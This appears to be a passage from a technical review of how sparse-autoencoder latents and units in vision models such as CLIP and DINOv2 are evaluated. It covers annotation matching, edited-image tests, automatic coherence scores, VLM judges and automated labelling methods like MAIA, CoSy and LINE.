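A group counts as active if any of its latents is active. This rule works well for absorption, since a "chicken" latent can cover the chickens that a "bird" latent misses, but it works badly for combinations. Klotz and colleagues motivate the method with the example of a striped belly, represented by one latent for stripes and one for bellies. A group containing those two latents would also be active for a striped wing or a plain belly. To pick out striped bellies, the procedure would have to require both latents to be active at once.

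Larger dictionaries also produce more accidental matches. An untrained SAE's score rose steadily with dictionary size, so Klotz and colleagues subtract it from the trained SAE's score. Even the best SAEs scored well below classifiers trained on the same activations using the annotations. CLIP therefore carries information about these attributes that the SAEs don't isolate in a few latents.

### Changing one thing in the picture

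A latent can match an annotation perfectly and still detect something else. In one dictionary, the four top images for the best single latent for "sports ball" in COCO were all related to tennis, and one of them contained no visible ball. Tennis and balls appear together so often that more photographs of the same kind wouldn't settle which of the two the latent detects, but editing the ball out of a photograph would.

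*LINE* tested a single volcano unit this way, and Klotz and colleagues made the test systematic. For birds, they gave an image-editing model a photograph, a second photograph showing the desired attribute, and instructions to change only that attribute, for example from a plain breast to a spotted one. This produced 2,933 usable pairs covering 43 attributes. For COCO, the model removed one kind of object from the scene, which gave 2,534 pairs. They didn't add objects, because a car inserted where a table had been would look absurd.

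For each pair, the group of latents matched to an attribute scores 1 if it switches on after the edit, −1 if it switches off, and 0 if it stays the same. The final score is the average for the added attribute minus the average for the removed one.

For example, a plain belly might become striped in 100 pairs of images. If the "striped" group switches on in 60 pairs and off in 5, its average is 0.55. If the "plain" group switches off in 40 and on in 10, its average is −0.30. The score is the difference between these averages, 0.85, out of a maximum of 2. For object removal, the maximum is 1 because nothing is added. Untrained SAEs scored close to zero, whereas some automatic measures of coherence hardly distinguished them from trained ones.

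This is better evidence than a match, but it depends on clean edits, which are hard to make. A classifier checked every pair, and people then reviewed all 2,504 COCO pairs that passed. They rejected 36%, mostly because part of the object was still there. For birds, people reviewed only the pairs the classifier flagged. In a blind check of 150 unflagged pairs, they rejected about 11%, so roughly a tenth of the bird pairs may be faulty.

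Klotz and colleagues also checked the groups of latents matched to attributes that an edit should have left alone. These groups switched on or off in 12% of cases for COCO and 21% for birds. They describe these rates as low, but the rate for birds seems rather high, given that the two pictures should differ in only one attribute. The editing model may have changed more than it was asked to, or the groups may overlap, as they would if "yellow head" and "yellow throat" shared a latent for yellow.

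### When a larger dictionary helps

Klotz and colleagues varied the dictionary from 128 to 4,096 latents. With more latents, an SAE often matched the annotations better but responded less reliably to the edits. The strength of this pattern depends on the type of SAE and on the images. Besides TopK and Matryoshka SAEs, they used BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents over a batch of images rather than for each image, and JumpReLU, which learns a separate threshold for every latent. The table shows the results for CLIP as the dictionary grew.

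| SAE | Birds: match | Birds: response to edits | COCO: match | COCO: response to edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | Rises up to 2,048 | Peaks early, then falls sharply | Rises, then levels off | Rises, then falls |
| BatchTopK | Peaks at 512 | Follows the match | Rises, then levels off | Rises, then falls |
| Matryoshka | Peaks at 256 | Follows the match | Rises, then levels off | Rises up to 2,048 |
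| JumpReLU | Mostly rises up to 4,096 | Roughly stable | Rises, then levels off | Falls only at 4,096 |

The clearest case is TopK on birds, where the larger dictionaries contain latents that pick out the right photographs by responding to the wrong features, perhaps because a latent for one species also picks out that species' striped belly. With DINOv2, the declines were mostly milder, and on birds the Matryoshka SAE responded best to edits at the largest dictionary sizes.

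Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size, which is reasonable for similar data, but they trained each SAE on a single image collection. For birds, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs with larger dictionaries had higher reconstruction error on new images, a sign that they had too many latents for such a narrow set of photographs. The Universal SAE learned its 6,144 latents from patches of a much more varied collection, so these results don't show that its dictionary is too large.

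The edited pairs could also test universality directly. The same two photographs can be run through DINOv2, SigLIP and a supervised ViT. If a shared latent detects balls, removing the ball should switch it off in all three models. A latent that responded to the ball in one model and the tennis court in another would fail this test, even if it fired on the same unedited photographs in both.

### Concepts that nobody annotated

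If Broden has no label for the concept a unit detects, the unit gets a poor score or a misleading label, as Bau and colleagues point out. The high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1 would probably score poorly, since annotators don't outline places where fine detail meets a blur. DINOv2's latents for converging lines and its "Elsewhere" concepts, which fire everywhere except on the object, have the same problem.

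Even among nameable concepts, the lists favour objects. Broden has 584 kinds of object, 47 textures and 11 colours, so it has separate labels for lamps and chandeliers but not for different shades of green. A model with many fine texture detectors would appear to have fewer concepts than one with many object detectors. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reduces this imbalance by testing latents on six collections (two of objects and one each of scenes, food, textures and facial expressions) and weighting them equally in the average, so the 47 textures count as much as ImageNet's 1,000 classes. It also chooses the best latents for a category on one set of images and scores them on another, which guards against chance matches.

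The categories can also be finer than the latents. For "orange upperparts", Klotz and colleagues found a group whose four top images all showed orange birds, but in three of them the orange was on the underside. Those three images were wrong according to the annotations, although a person asked what all four had in common would correctly say "orange bird".

Klotz and colleagues suspect that some unmatched latents represent backgrounds or simple visual properties that are important to the model but not annotated. Edited images could test these latents too, because editing doesn't require a list of annotated concepts. Someone could blur one side of a boundary or straighten a set of converging lines and see whether the latent responds, but they would first need to guess what it detects.

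## Scoring coherence automatically

A latent can be coherent even if no annotator has labelled its concept. To find such latents without paying people to look at them, researchers use another model to judge whether the images that activate a latent resemble one another. This makes it practical to score every latent in a dictionary, but the results depend on which visual features that model can detect.

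### Similarity weighted by activation

Pach, Karthik and colleagues proposed the MonoSemanticity score in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025). They run a large set of images through a judge, usually DINOv2, which turns each image into a vector. The similarity *s*ᵢⱼ of images *i* and *j* is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. They also rescale the latent's activations so that the lowest in the set becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. With *w*ᵢ for the rescaled activation on image *i*, the score is

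MS = Σ wᵢwⱼsᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢwⱼ

where both sums run over all pairs of different images. A pair counts heavily only if both images activate the latent strongly, so nobody has to decide how many top images to include.

Suppose a latent has activations of 10 and 8 on two photographs of parrots, 2 on a photograph of a ruler, and 0 on everything else. The rescaled activations are 1, 0.8 and 0.2.

| Pair | Weight | Similarity | Product |
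|---|---|---|---|
| Parrot 1, parrot 2 | 0.80 | 0.9 | 0.720 |
| Parrot 1, ruler | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.020 |
| Parrot 2, ruler | 0.16 | 0.2 | 0.032 |
| Total | 1.16 | | 0.772 |

The score is 0.772 / 1.16, or 0.67. If the ruler activated the latent as strongly as the first parrot, the score would drop to 0.38.

The formula printed in the study divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. The researchers can't have calculated their results this way, because a latent that fires on a few dozen of 50,000 images would score almost 0 no matter how similar those images were, and they report scores as high as 1.00.

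### Why units score so low

Pach and colleagues applied the score to CLIP. In every layer they tested, the best single unit scored 0.01. With an SAE that had only as many latents as the layer had units, the best latent scored between 0.57 and 0.86, depending on the layer and the type of SAE. They conclude that SAEs separate concepts much better than units do.

This result agrees in direction with the human experiments, but the size of the gap is misleading. The units' scores averaged 0.0135 in every layer and hardly varied between units. Yet in Zimmermann and colleagues' experiments, people predicted the responses of randomly chosen units about 80% of the time, so units can't all be equally incoherent. The likely cause is the rescaling. A unit has some activation, positive or negative, on nearly every image, so an ordinary image still has a substantial weight after rescaling, and the score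 comes close to the average similarity of all pairs in the collection. An SAE latent is exactly 0 on most images, which removes them from the score, so sparsity raises the score as well as coherence.

A different problem is that very rare latents can get extreme scores. In the largest SAEs on CLIP's last layer, about 22 of 49,152 latents are active per image, so an average latent fires on about 23 of 50,000 images, and many must fire on fewer. A latent that fired on two nearly identical photographs would score close to 1.00, and one that fired on two unrelated photographs could score below 0. As the dictionary grew from the layer's width to 64 times that width, the best score rose to 1.00 and the worst fell from 0.01 to about −0.1, while the average stayed roughly the same. A very high best score is therefore weak evidence that a large dictionary has found cleaner concepts.

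Pach and colleagues also varied the number of active latents per image. With one, the average score was 0.37, but the SAE explained only 31% of the variance in the activations. With 50, the score fell to 0.07 and the explained variance rose to 75%. Choosing an SAE by this score alone would therefore favour one that leaves most of the variance unexplained.

### Agreement with people

To check the score against human judgement, Pach and colleagues showed people two grids, each with the 16 images that most activated one latent or unit. They asked, "Which set of images looks more similar and focused on the same thing?" Three people judged each of 1,000 pairs, and the majority answer counted. In all, 71 people took part.

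| Difference between the two scores | Pairs | Majority chose the higher-scoring grid |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.1 | 126 | 56% |
| 0.1–0.2 | 134 | 66% |
| 0.2–0.3 | 116 | 71% |
| 0.3–0.4 | 125 | 81% |
| 0.4–0.5 | 116 | 85% |
| 0.5–0.6 | 114 | 93% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 122 | 94% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 84 | 96% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 63 | 100% |

The study's text gives the agreement for the widest gap as 93.5% instead of 100%. Either way, people nearly always agreed with the score when the gap was large.

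The overall agreement of 79% is harder to interpret, because the researchers deliberately included about as many pairs with large score differences as with small ones, while most pairs of latents differ only a little. In two of the SAEs that supplied the grids, scores averaged about 0.2, with a standard deviation of slightly under 0.2. A typical comparison therefore belongs in the first few rows, where people's judgements match the score 56 to 71% of the time. The score can separate a very coherent latent from an incoherent one, but it is unreliable for deciding which of two ordinary latents is more coherent.

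When CLIP replaced DINOv2, the agreement with people was nearly the same, but the scores were much higher because CLIP gives even unrelated photographs a fairly high similarity. Units now averaged 0.48, and latents mostly averaged between 0.5 and 0.63. A score of 0.5 would therefore be excellent with DINOv2 but unremarkable with CLIP.

### A machine that takes the prediction test

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, automated the prediction task, in which people pick which of two new images excites a unit more. Their machine interpretability score replaces the person with DreamSim, a similarity measure built from vision models and adjusted to match people's judgements of which images look alike. For each new image, the program takes the average similarity to the strong references and subtracts the average similarity to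 the weak ones. The more the correct image's result exceeds the other's, the higher the probability the program assigns to a correct answer. The score is this probability averaged over many such tasks.

The score correlated well with the human results for the same units. The researchers then used it to choose new units, and people did better on those it ranked as easy than on those it ranked as hard. This second result supports the score more strongly than the correlation alone, because the score predicted results that hadn't been collected yet.

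They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 models. Models that classified images more accurately tended to have less interpretable units, and the same trade-off appeared during training. Interpretability also varied with a layer's width and position. The human experiment on nine models had found no benefit from scale, and the larger comparison suggests that the units of better classifiers may even be somewhat less interpretable.

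Like people, the machine can choose correctly by ruling out the wrong answer, because it also compares each new image with the weak references. Small differences between models' machine scores therefore need the same correction as differences between their human scores.

### A vision-language model as judge

A similarity measure produces only a number, whereas a VLM can also describe the part of the image where a unit responded.

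*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* uses GPT-5.4 to judge whether one visual feature explains a unit's top 20 images. The prompt directs the model to focus on the regions highlighted by the activation maps. Under the prompt's criteria, a shared feature such as stripes, curved edges or glossy surfaces counts even when the objects differ, and it needn't be easy to name. The model outputs yes or no with a short description.

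Dravid, Bahri and colleagues repeated the procedure with between 2 and 50 images per unit. The judge labelled fewer units monosemantic when given more images, though the rates began to level off at around 20 images. The gap between units with and without a match in another model stayed about the same, so the comparison between the two groups is more reliable than the percentage for either group.

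They also tested whether the judge could predict which new images would strongly activate a unit. After seeing the unit's top 20 images, GPT-5.4 received ten new ones without activation maps. Five were the next most activating images, and five were chosen at random from the lower half of the unit's activation range. It classified 79% of them correctly, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Of the images it labelled as strongly activating, 87% were, but it missed 30% of the strongly activating images.

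This shows that the judge extracts information from the grid, but it is only indirect evidence that its yes-or-no verdicts are right. If they are, predictions should be more accurate for units the judge called monosemantic, but the published accuracy covers all the sampled units together. The new images also came from the two ends of the range, which are the easiest to tell apart, and the study doesn't compare the judge's answers with people's.

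Excess kurtosis, a measure that needs no judge, provides some support. It is high when a unit usually stays near its typical level but occasionally departs from it sharply. In OpenCLIP, it rose with model size for matched units and stayed flat or fell slightly for the rest, much like the VLM's judgments. But kurtosis shows only that a unit responds rarely and strongly, so a unit that responded this way to both parrots and rulers would also score high.

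Mencattini and colleagues give Claude Haiku 4.5 seven images, each beside a copy with the active region marked in red. They ask it to grade how consistently the marked regions show the same thing, rather than give a yes or no.

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 10 | One clear concept fits every image |
| 8–9 | One clear concept, with a single near miss |
| 6–7 | One concept fits most images |
| 4–5 | About half the images share a concept, or there are two groups of similar size |
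| 2–3 | A loose resemblance, or three or more groups |
| 1 | Nothing in common |

A second grade measures how completely the active region covers the object and how tightly it fits. The judge doesn't know which SAE produced a latent or which annotated class the latent matched. Spatial-SAE, the paper's method for keeping a concept in one piece, received higher average grades than ordinary SAEs on both scales for all four types of SAE.

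The blinding makes this a fair comparison of the two methods. The comparison doesn't show how coherent a typical latent is, because the researchers chose the latent that best matched each annotated class, and those classes are mostly objects and surfaces. The judge also grades fit against its own description, so a latent that fired on the wheels of cars and was described as "wheels" would get a good grade even if the annotated class was "car". No humans rated the same images, and nearly every set received a single rating, so the study can't show how much the grades would vary between judges.

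### Trained, untrained and random

A coherence score should be lower for an SAE that has learned nothing. Klotz and colleagues compared three conditions on CLIP's activations for their bird photographs and for COCO: trained SAEs, an SAE with its initial random weights, and random activations. Averaged over all latents, the MonoSemanticity score hardly differed between the conditions on either collection. Another monosemanticity measure, which trains a predictor to link latents with attributes, distinguished the conditions on COCO but not on the bird photographs. A measure of how well an SAE preserves which images are neighbours was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones. Scores based on matches with annotations and on responses to edited images did drop clearly in the random conditions.

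Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that monosemanticity scores weren't designed to grade a whole SAE. An average can hide large differences between latents. In Pach and colleagues' results for CLIP, the standard deviation of the latents' scores was often as large as the average. A trained SAE could have many more excellent latents than an untrained one and still have a similar average if most of its latents scored low. The bird result may also be due to every photograph showing a bird, which could make even a random selection look fairly uniform to the judge. This wouldn't explain the result for COCO, which has varied scenes.

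With that caveat, the score can still be used to rank single latents, but it needs a baseline. Even an untrained latent picks out images that lie in some direction of CLIP's activation space, and these images may well resemble one another. To decide whether 0.3 is a good score, a researcher needs to know how often untrained latents that fire on the same number of images reach 0.3. The number of images should match because latents that fire on very few images can get extreme scores by chance.

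The baseline probably has to be separate for each model too. In *ViSAEBench*, Gohil, Sheng and Feng trained 60 SAEs on activations from five ViTs of the same size and scored them on seven measures of quality. The choice of ViT explained more than 90% of the variance on three measures and more than 60% on five. Reconstruction error was the only measure for which the SAE's settings mattered most. In the clearest case, SAEs trained on a masked autoencoder showed no more spatial structure than chance under any setting, while those trained on the other four models showed a lot.

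These differences may be real, since one model's representation may be easier to divide into coherent concepts than another's. But a score from a single model is weak evidence of how good the SAE is. And if a shared latent scores higher in SigLIP than in DINOv2, that may reflect a general difference between the two models rather than anything about the concept.

Gohil and colleagues also found that monosemanticity doesn't predict how well an SAE's latents support fine-grained classification. That doesn't necessarily make monosemanticity a poor measure of coherence, because a latent that fires on all birds and nothing else is perfectly coherent but useless for telling a sparrow from a finch.

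### The judge is also a vision model

There is a more basic objection to using these scores as evidence that shared concepts make sense to people.

1. An automatic score is high when the judge represents a latent's images as alike, or finds a feature that they share.
2. The judge is a vision model or contains one, and it learned from photographs much like those used to train the models under study.
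3. Vision models trained on such photographs develop some of the same concepts.
4. The judge will therefore tend to approve of concepts that vision models share, even when people see nothing in common, and to miss what people see but vision models don't represent.
5. So a high score for shared concepts isn't independent evidence that people would find them coherent.

Scoring is most circular when the judge is one of the models under study. Suppose DINOv2 is used to score a latent from an SAE trained on the same DINOv2 vectors that are used to compare images. Each vector has length 1, and the vectors for two images that activate the latent each have a component of 0.5 along its direction. That direction alone adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the images' similarity, whatever they look like to a person. DINOv2 is also one of the three models in the Universal SAE, so it would be a poor judge for that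 dictionary. Pach and colleagues avoid this direct overlap in their main results by using DINOv2 to judge CLIP.

If a different model is the judge, the strength of the objection depends on how many concepts the two models share. Even the most universal dimensions in Mahner and colleagues' study were far from perfectly shared, so a judge won't automatically score everything another model represents as coherent. VLMs have also learned from human language, and a prompt can direct them to particular features. But a VLM receives the picture through an image encoder, so it can't describe a difference that the encoder has discarded.

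Mahner and colleagues' raters could make no sense of only 4% of the highly universal dimensions, which suggests that vision models rarely share broad groupings that people can't see. An SAE with thousands of narrower latents could contain more such cases.

Comparing a score with human answers, as Pach and colleagues did, shows that the judge's criteria aren't entirely foreign to people. It is much weaker evidence about the cases that matter for the objection, because they may be rare. If people and the judge disagreed about 4% of latents, only about 8% of randomly chosen pairs would include one of them. Those pairs could easily go unnoticed among the ordinary disagreements in a study with 79% agreement. DINOv2 and CLIP agree with people about equally often, but that doesn't help much, since both are vision models and could miss the same things.

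DreamSim goes further by adjusting the model that scores similarity to match human judgements. But this probably works better for reweighting features that the underlying models already represent than for adding ones they lack.

A more informative test would deliberately look for cases where people and the automatic score disagree. Researchers could take latents that recur in many models, select those with very high and very low automatic scores, and give people the prediction task. If people couldn't predict shared latents with high scores, that would be direct evidence for the objection. Latents that people predicted easily despite low scores would show which concepts the automatic judge fails to detect.

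### Whole images and small details

Automatic scoring is likely to miss some coherent concepts, including colours and textures. Suppose a latent responds to yellow and its top images show a taxi, a lemon and a raincoat. A person who sees the active regions will say "yellow" at once. But DINOv2 compares the whole photographs, which show a street, a kitchen and a child in the rain, so the latent will get a low MonoSemanticity score. A latent for taxis will score much higher, although it is no more coherent.

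Pach and colleagues' results fit this pattern. For one type of SAE with four times as many latents as units, the average score was 0.04 in layer 11 of CLIP, 0.08 in layer 17 and about 0.2 in the last layers. Latents in the earlier layers may be less coherent, or more of them may represent simple properties that the score undervalues. We can't tell which from the human comparison, because it used only latents and units from final layers. The participants also saw whole images without highlighted regions, so they were at the same disadvantage as the judge.

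The score also tends to be higher for narrow concepts than for broad ones. Pach and colleagues trained a Matryoshka SAE on photographs of plants and animals, with five groups of latents meant to run from general to specific. The average score rose from 0.06 in the most general group to 0.24 in the most specific. A latent for all birds covers more varied images than a latent for one kind of duck, so it will usually score lower even if it activates only on birds. Dravid and colleagues describe a similar ambiguity for VLM judges, where a unit that responds to cats and dogs can be counted as having one concept at the level of mammals or two at the level of species.

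Highlighting the active region removes much of the bias against colours and textures, but it puts concepts that depend on the rest of the picture, such as DINOv2's "Elsewhere" concepts, at a disadvantage. Mencattini and colleagues tell their judge to describe the highlighted regions rather than the whole image, so it would probably give such concepts a low grade. A judge would need to compare the active regions, the inactive regions and the whole images separately to grade yellow, taxis and "everything but the rabbit" fairly.

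## Labels written by machines and how they are checked

A set of images can be coherent and still have the wrong label. In *Rosetta Neurons*, for example, the pictures of a red hat fitted both "hat" and "red", and only generated images showed that "red" was the right label. A coherence score couldn't have distinguished the two labels, because it depends only on the images.

A label is in effect a prediction of what the units will respond to. If "red" is right, they should respond to a red car but not to a blue hat, and if "hat" is right, they should do the opposite.

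### From captions to experiments

Network Dissection could only choose from concepts that people had already annotated. In 2022, Hernandez and colleagues removed this limit with MILAN, a captioning network trained on human-written descriptions. It produces a free-form phrase for the images that most activate a unit. In 2023, Oikarinen and Weng introduced CLIP-Dissect, which again chooses from a list of phrases but needs no annotated images. CLIP places images and text in the same vector space, so CLIP-Dissect can search for the phrase that best fits the activating images.

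Both methods describe images that a unit has already responded to. MAIA, from Shaham and colleagues in 2024, was among the first agents to run their own tests. It is a language model that uses tools to inspect the top images, generate or edit others, and see how the unit responds before it writes a description. In the red hat example, it could test images of a blue hat and a red car to see whether the unit responds to the hat or the colour.

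An open-source successor, OpenMAIA, is still in use. *AnyBottle* (2026) reuses its final prompt, which instructs the agent to answer after 25 rounds and to join concepts with "OR" if the unit responds to more than one.

Many studies still generate labels in a single step. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) used GPT-5.5 to label each latent from its top 25 images. In *ConceptScope*, Choi and Lim (2025) had GPT-4o describe latents from their top images and active regions, but only to help readers. Their method sorts concepts without using these descriptions, so a wrong one can mislead readers without affecting the sorting.

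### Too broad and too narrow

Suppose a latent is active on 100 of 1,000 photographs. Of the 1,000, 300 show animals, including 110 that show dogs, and 60 of those 110 show a dog's face. The latent is active on 96 of the dog photographs, including 58 of the 60 that show a face, and on four photographs of foxes.

| Label | Recall: active images that fit the label | Precision: images fitting the label that are active | IoU |
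|---|---|---|---|
| "dog face" | 58/100 = 0.58 | 58/60 = 0.97 | 0.57 |
| "dog" | 96/100 = 0.96 | 96/110 = 0.87 | 0.84 |
| "animal" | 100/100 = 1.00 | 100/300 = 0.33 | 0.33 |

Recall alone favours "animal", and precision alone favours "dog face". Only the IoU, which counts both kinds of error, favours "dog".

These definitions come from *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025), which treats the label as a prediction of the activation. Klotz and colleagues treated the activation as a prediction of the annotation, so they used the two terms the other way round.

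A very common check is to show people a unit's top images and ask whether the label fits. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this measures only recall. In the example, "animal" would pass perfectly because the people checking it never see the 200 animals that leave the latent inactive.

### Testing a label without a viewer

One automatic test uses the label to predict activations on new images. A model such as SigLIP rates how well each image fits the label, and the score is the correlation between these ratings and the unit's activations. The test covers the whole range of activations, but it works only for concepts that the rating model can recognise.

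*From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) used a harder version of this test, with pairs of images that looked alike overall but activated a latent very differently. GPT-5.6-Terra had to pick the more activating image using either a text label it had written from the top images or various kinds of visual evidence. The table gives the range of accuracies for latents from DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. Guessing would score 50%.

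| Evidence | Two bird collections and one of cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Text label | 59–63% | 71–74% |
| Top images | 61–67% | 72–75% |
| Top images and weakly activating ones | 68–73% | 74–77% |
| The same, plus reconstructions | 69–75% | 74–76% |

To make the reconstructions, the researchers turned a latent up or down and converted the altered activations back into an image with a decoder. This can distinguish a texture from a colour when the two always occur together in photographs.

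The text label did worse than the top images in every case, so the model lost some information when it described the images in words. The weakly activating images helped more than the reconstructions, presumably because they show what the latent does not respond to. The figures apply only to rare latents that respond mainly to the foreground, since Gu and colleagues excluded the others.

The other automatic test works in the opposite direction, from the label to new images. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, give the label to an image generator, run the results through the network and compare the unit's activations with those for a control set of ordinary photographs. They use two scores:

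AUC = share of pairs in which the generated image activates the unit more than the control photograph does

MAD = (mean activation on generated images − mean on controls) / standard deviation on controls

To validate the method, Kopf and colleagues tested output units, whose correct labels are known because each unit stands for a class. In a ResNet18, the correct labels had an average AUC of 0.98 and random labels 0.47, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. When they applied the test to existing labelling methods, the labels were generally less accurate in lower layers, possibly because colours and textures are harder to describe in a prompt than objects.

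A high AUC doesn't show that a label is complete. Generated dog faces would activate the latent in the example more strongly than nearly all ordinary photographs do, so "dog face" would get a high AUC even though it doesn't describe 42 of the 100 active images.

### Which measures notice a wrong label

Oikarinen and colleagues tested whether 18 measures could detect labels that are too narrow or too broad. They started with a good label for a unit and the list of images that fit it. They removed a random half of the list to imitate a label that is too narrow, and added random images to the original list until it doubled in length to imitate one that is too broad. A measure passed if its score dropped noticeably for more than 90% of units in both tests, with real units and with simulated ones.

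| Result | Measures |
|---|---|
| Passed both tests | Correlation, cosine similarity, F₁, IoU, area under the precision-recall curve |
| Often missed labels that were too narrow | Precision, both CoSy scores, one version of balanced accuracy |
| Often missed labels that were too broad | Recall, another version of AUC, balanced accuracy, correlation on a sample in which half the images are top-activating |
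| Often missed both | Accuracy, rank correlation |

Results for the remaining two measures were inconclusive.

Most of the failures involve rare concepts. Suppose a latent fires on 20 of 50,000 images and its label fits exactly those 20. If the label is broadened to fit 20 more, accuracy drops from 100% to 99.96%, because the label still correctly excludes the other 49,960 images, but the IoU drops from 1 to 0.5. SAE latents often fire this rarely, so the choice of measure matters even more for them than for units.

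Image sampling also matters. Correlation passed when the images were sampled uniformly but failed when half of them came from the top of the unit's activation range. Oversampling strong activations makes correlation behave more like recall.

The results were nearly identical when the researchers used real broader categories, such as "animal" instead of "dog", which imitate bad labels more realistically than removing and adding images at random. Correlation was also best at distinguishing correct labels from incorrect ones on units with known concepts. Passing the tests is only a minimum requirement. Cosine similarity passed, for example, but it is very sensitive to a unit's average activation.

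### Improving a label by trial and error

*LINE* (April 2026) makes the generation test part of the labelling itself. It needs a unit's activations but not the network's weights.

1. The program runs 50 photographs of each ImageNet class through the network. It starts a scoreboard with the five class names that activate the unit most and five random ones, and scores all ten on generated images.
2. A small language model reads the scoreboard and proposes a new concept. From "strawberry" and "cherry", for instance, it might propose "red fruit".
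3. An image generator makes five pictures of the concept, varying the angle and lighting.
4. The unit's average activation on these pictures becomes the concept's score, which joins the scoreboard.
5. After ten rounds, the language model proposes a summary of the three best concepts. The program scores this too and returns the highest-scoring concept overall.

For one unit, the scoreboard started with names such as "pool table" and "dumbbell", and the search led to "weightlifting", which scored higher than the summary, "table-based exercise". On average, a quarter of the winning labels were not in the initial vocabulary.

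LINE's labels averaged an AUC of 0.95 on CoSy across six combinations of network and training data, compared with 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect. But LINE searches for labels whose generated pictures activate the unit, and CoSy scores labels by the same criterion, here using the same image generator. When the researchers switched LINE to a different generator, its CoSy scores dropped but stayed above those of the other methods.

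The correlation test uses no generated images, so it is a fairer comparison. LINE again came first, with an average correlation of 0.047. The next best, Describe-and-Dissect, had 0.041, and CLIP-Dissect had 0.024. These values are very low. Other studies report correlations of 0.2 or more, so the way SigLIP's ratings are scaled may be part of the reason. Even so, the results suggest a label can have a near-perfect AUC but predict little about how the unit responds to ordinary photographs.

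LINE's search also depends on the class names it starts with. For a feature associated with graduation attire, none of those names was related to the concept, and LINE never found it.

### Comparing active images with inactive ones

A unit that detects cartons may have cats in many of its top images, because cats like to sit in cartons. To address this, Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, pair each top image with a similar-looking one that activates the unit less than average. For example, a photograph of a cat in a carton might be paired with one of a cat on a sofa.

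The partners help twice. First, a VLM sees both sets and proposes concepts that are present in all the active images and absent from the others. With both sets, it produced 529 different labels among 600 proposals, compared with 390 when it saw only the active images. Then, to choose among the candidates, the method turns every image into a CLIP vector of length 1 and subtracts what the active image *x*⁺ has in common with its partner *x*⁻:

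v = x⁺ − γ(x⁺ · x⁻)x⁻

Here γ sets the strength of the subtraction, from 0 to 1. The method adds up the results for all the pairs, giving more weight to images with higher activations, and picks the label whose text vector best matches the total.

Suppose, in a simplified space, that the first number stands for "carton" and the second for "cat". An image of a cat in a carton is (0.6, 0.8), and its partner, an image of a cat alone, is (0, 1). Without subtraction, "cat" scores higher than "carton", 0.8 to 0.6. The dot product of the two images is 0.8, so full subtraction gives (0.6, 0.8) − 0.8 × (0, 1) = (0.6, 0), and "carton" scores higher, 0.6 to 0.

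In one real case, other methods labelled a latent "spider" or "garden spider" because nearly all its top images showed a spider. The new method labelled it "spider web", and the latent responded much more strongly to generated images of webs. One of its top images also showed a web with no spider.

The table compares four methods on two sets of ResNet units and two sets of SAE latents. All four choose from the same kinds of candidate labels, including the VLM's. The first score is the average activation on images generated from the label, as a percentage of the unit's maximum on photographs. The second is the correlation test.

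| Method | Activation on generated images | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive Semantic Projection | 45.0% | 0.257 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 42.5% | 0.251 |
| Linear Explanations | 40.1% | 0.283 |
| SemanticLens | 39.6% | 0.248 |

The best method depends on the measure. Linear Explanations, from Oikarinen and Weng, fits concepts to a unit's entire range of activations, which gives it an advantage in the correlation test. The contrastive method works from the top images and does best at exciting the unit strongly. Correlation is more relevant for predicting responses to ordinary photographs.

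Subtracting too much can also produce a wrong label. One latent responded to elephants, and the partner images showed other animals in the same habitat. Full subtraction removed most of what elephants share with other animals, and the resulting label was "elephant tree", a plant. Half-strength subtraction gave "African elephant". Bouanani and colleagues don't yet have a principled way to set the strength, and they didn't ask people to judge the labels.

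### Human checks for 72 cents a label

Ideally, people would judge whether a label fits each image in a dataset, and researchers would correlate their answers with the unit's activations. With three raters for each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, this costs about $600 per label. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), also known as *Beyond Top Activations*, presents a much cheaper way to estimate the correlation.

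A random sample of images doesn't work well for rare concepts. If a concept appears in 50 of 50,000 images, a sample of 90 will usually contain none of them. The researchers therefore sampled images in proportion to how much each was likely to affect the correlation. With *a* for the unit's activation and *c* for SigLIP's estimate of whether the image fits the label, both rescaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the chance of picking an image is roughly proportional to

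|a × c|

The sampling method often picks strongly activating images that seem to fit the label. To avoid bias, each answer counts less the more likely its image was to be picked. The method matched the accuracy of random sampling with about a thirtieth of the labels.

Raters also made mistakes in about 13% of their answers. For a rare concept, false positives can outnumber true ones, so the researchers used Bayes' rule to combine the answers with a prior probability. For example, if an image shows a lizard, a rater is 6.7 times (0.87/0.13) as likely to say "yes" as if it doesn't. If only 1% of images show lizards and two raters both say "yes", the probability that the image shows one is 31%. If SigLIP had already estimated the probability at 50%, the same two answers would raise it to 98%. Using SigLIP's estimates as the prior cut the number of ratings needed by another factor of five.

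Together, the two steps reduced the estimated cost of the study from $108,000 to $720. The $720 paid for the rating of 1,000 labels, which came from five methods applied to 100 units in each of two networks. Two raters judged each of 90 images per label.

| Method | Average correlation with human answers |
|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.195 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.160 |
| MAIA | 0.125 |
| INVERT | 0.122 |
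| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.120 |

Linear Explanations ranked first, although here it could use only one concept per unit. MAIA, which can run experiments, did no better than much simpler methods. It was also expensive, at $65 for 100 units of one network and $116 for 100 units of the other. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest two reasons for the weak performance. Relying on the strongest activations produces narrow labels, and the quality of labels from language models varies more from unit to unit.

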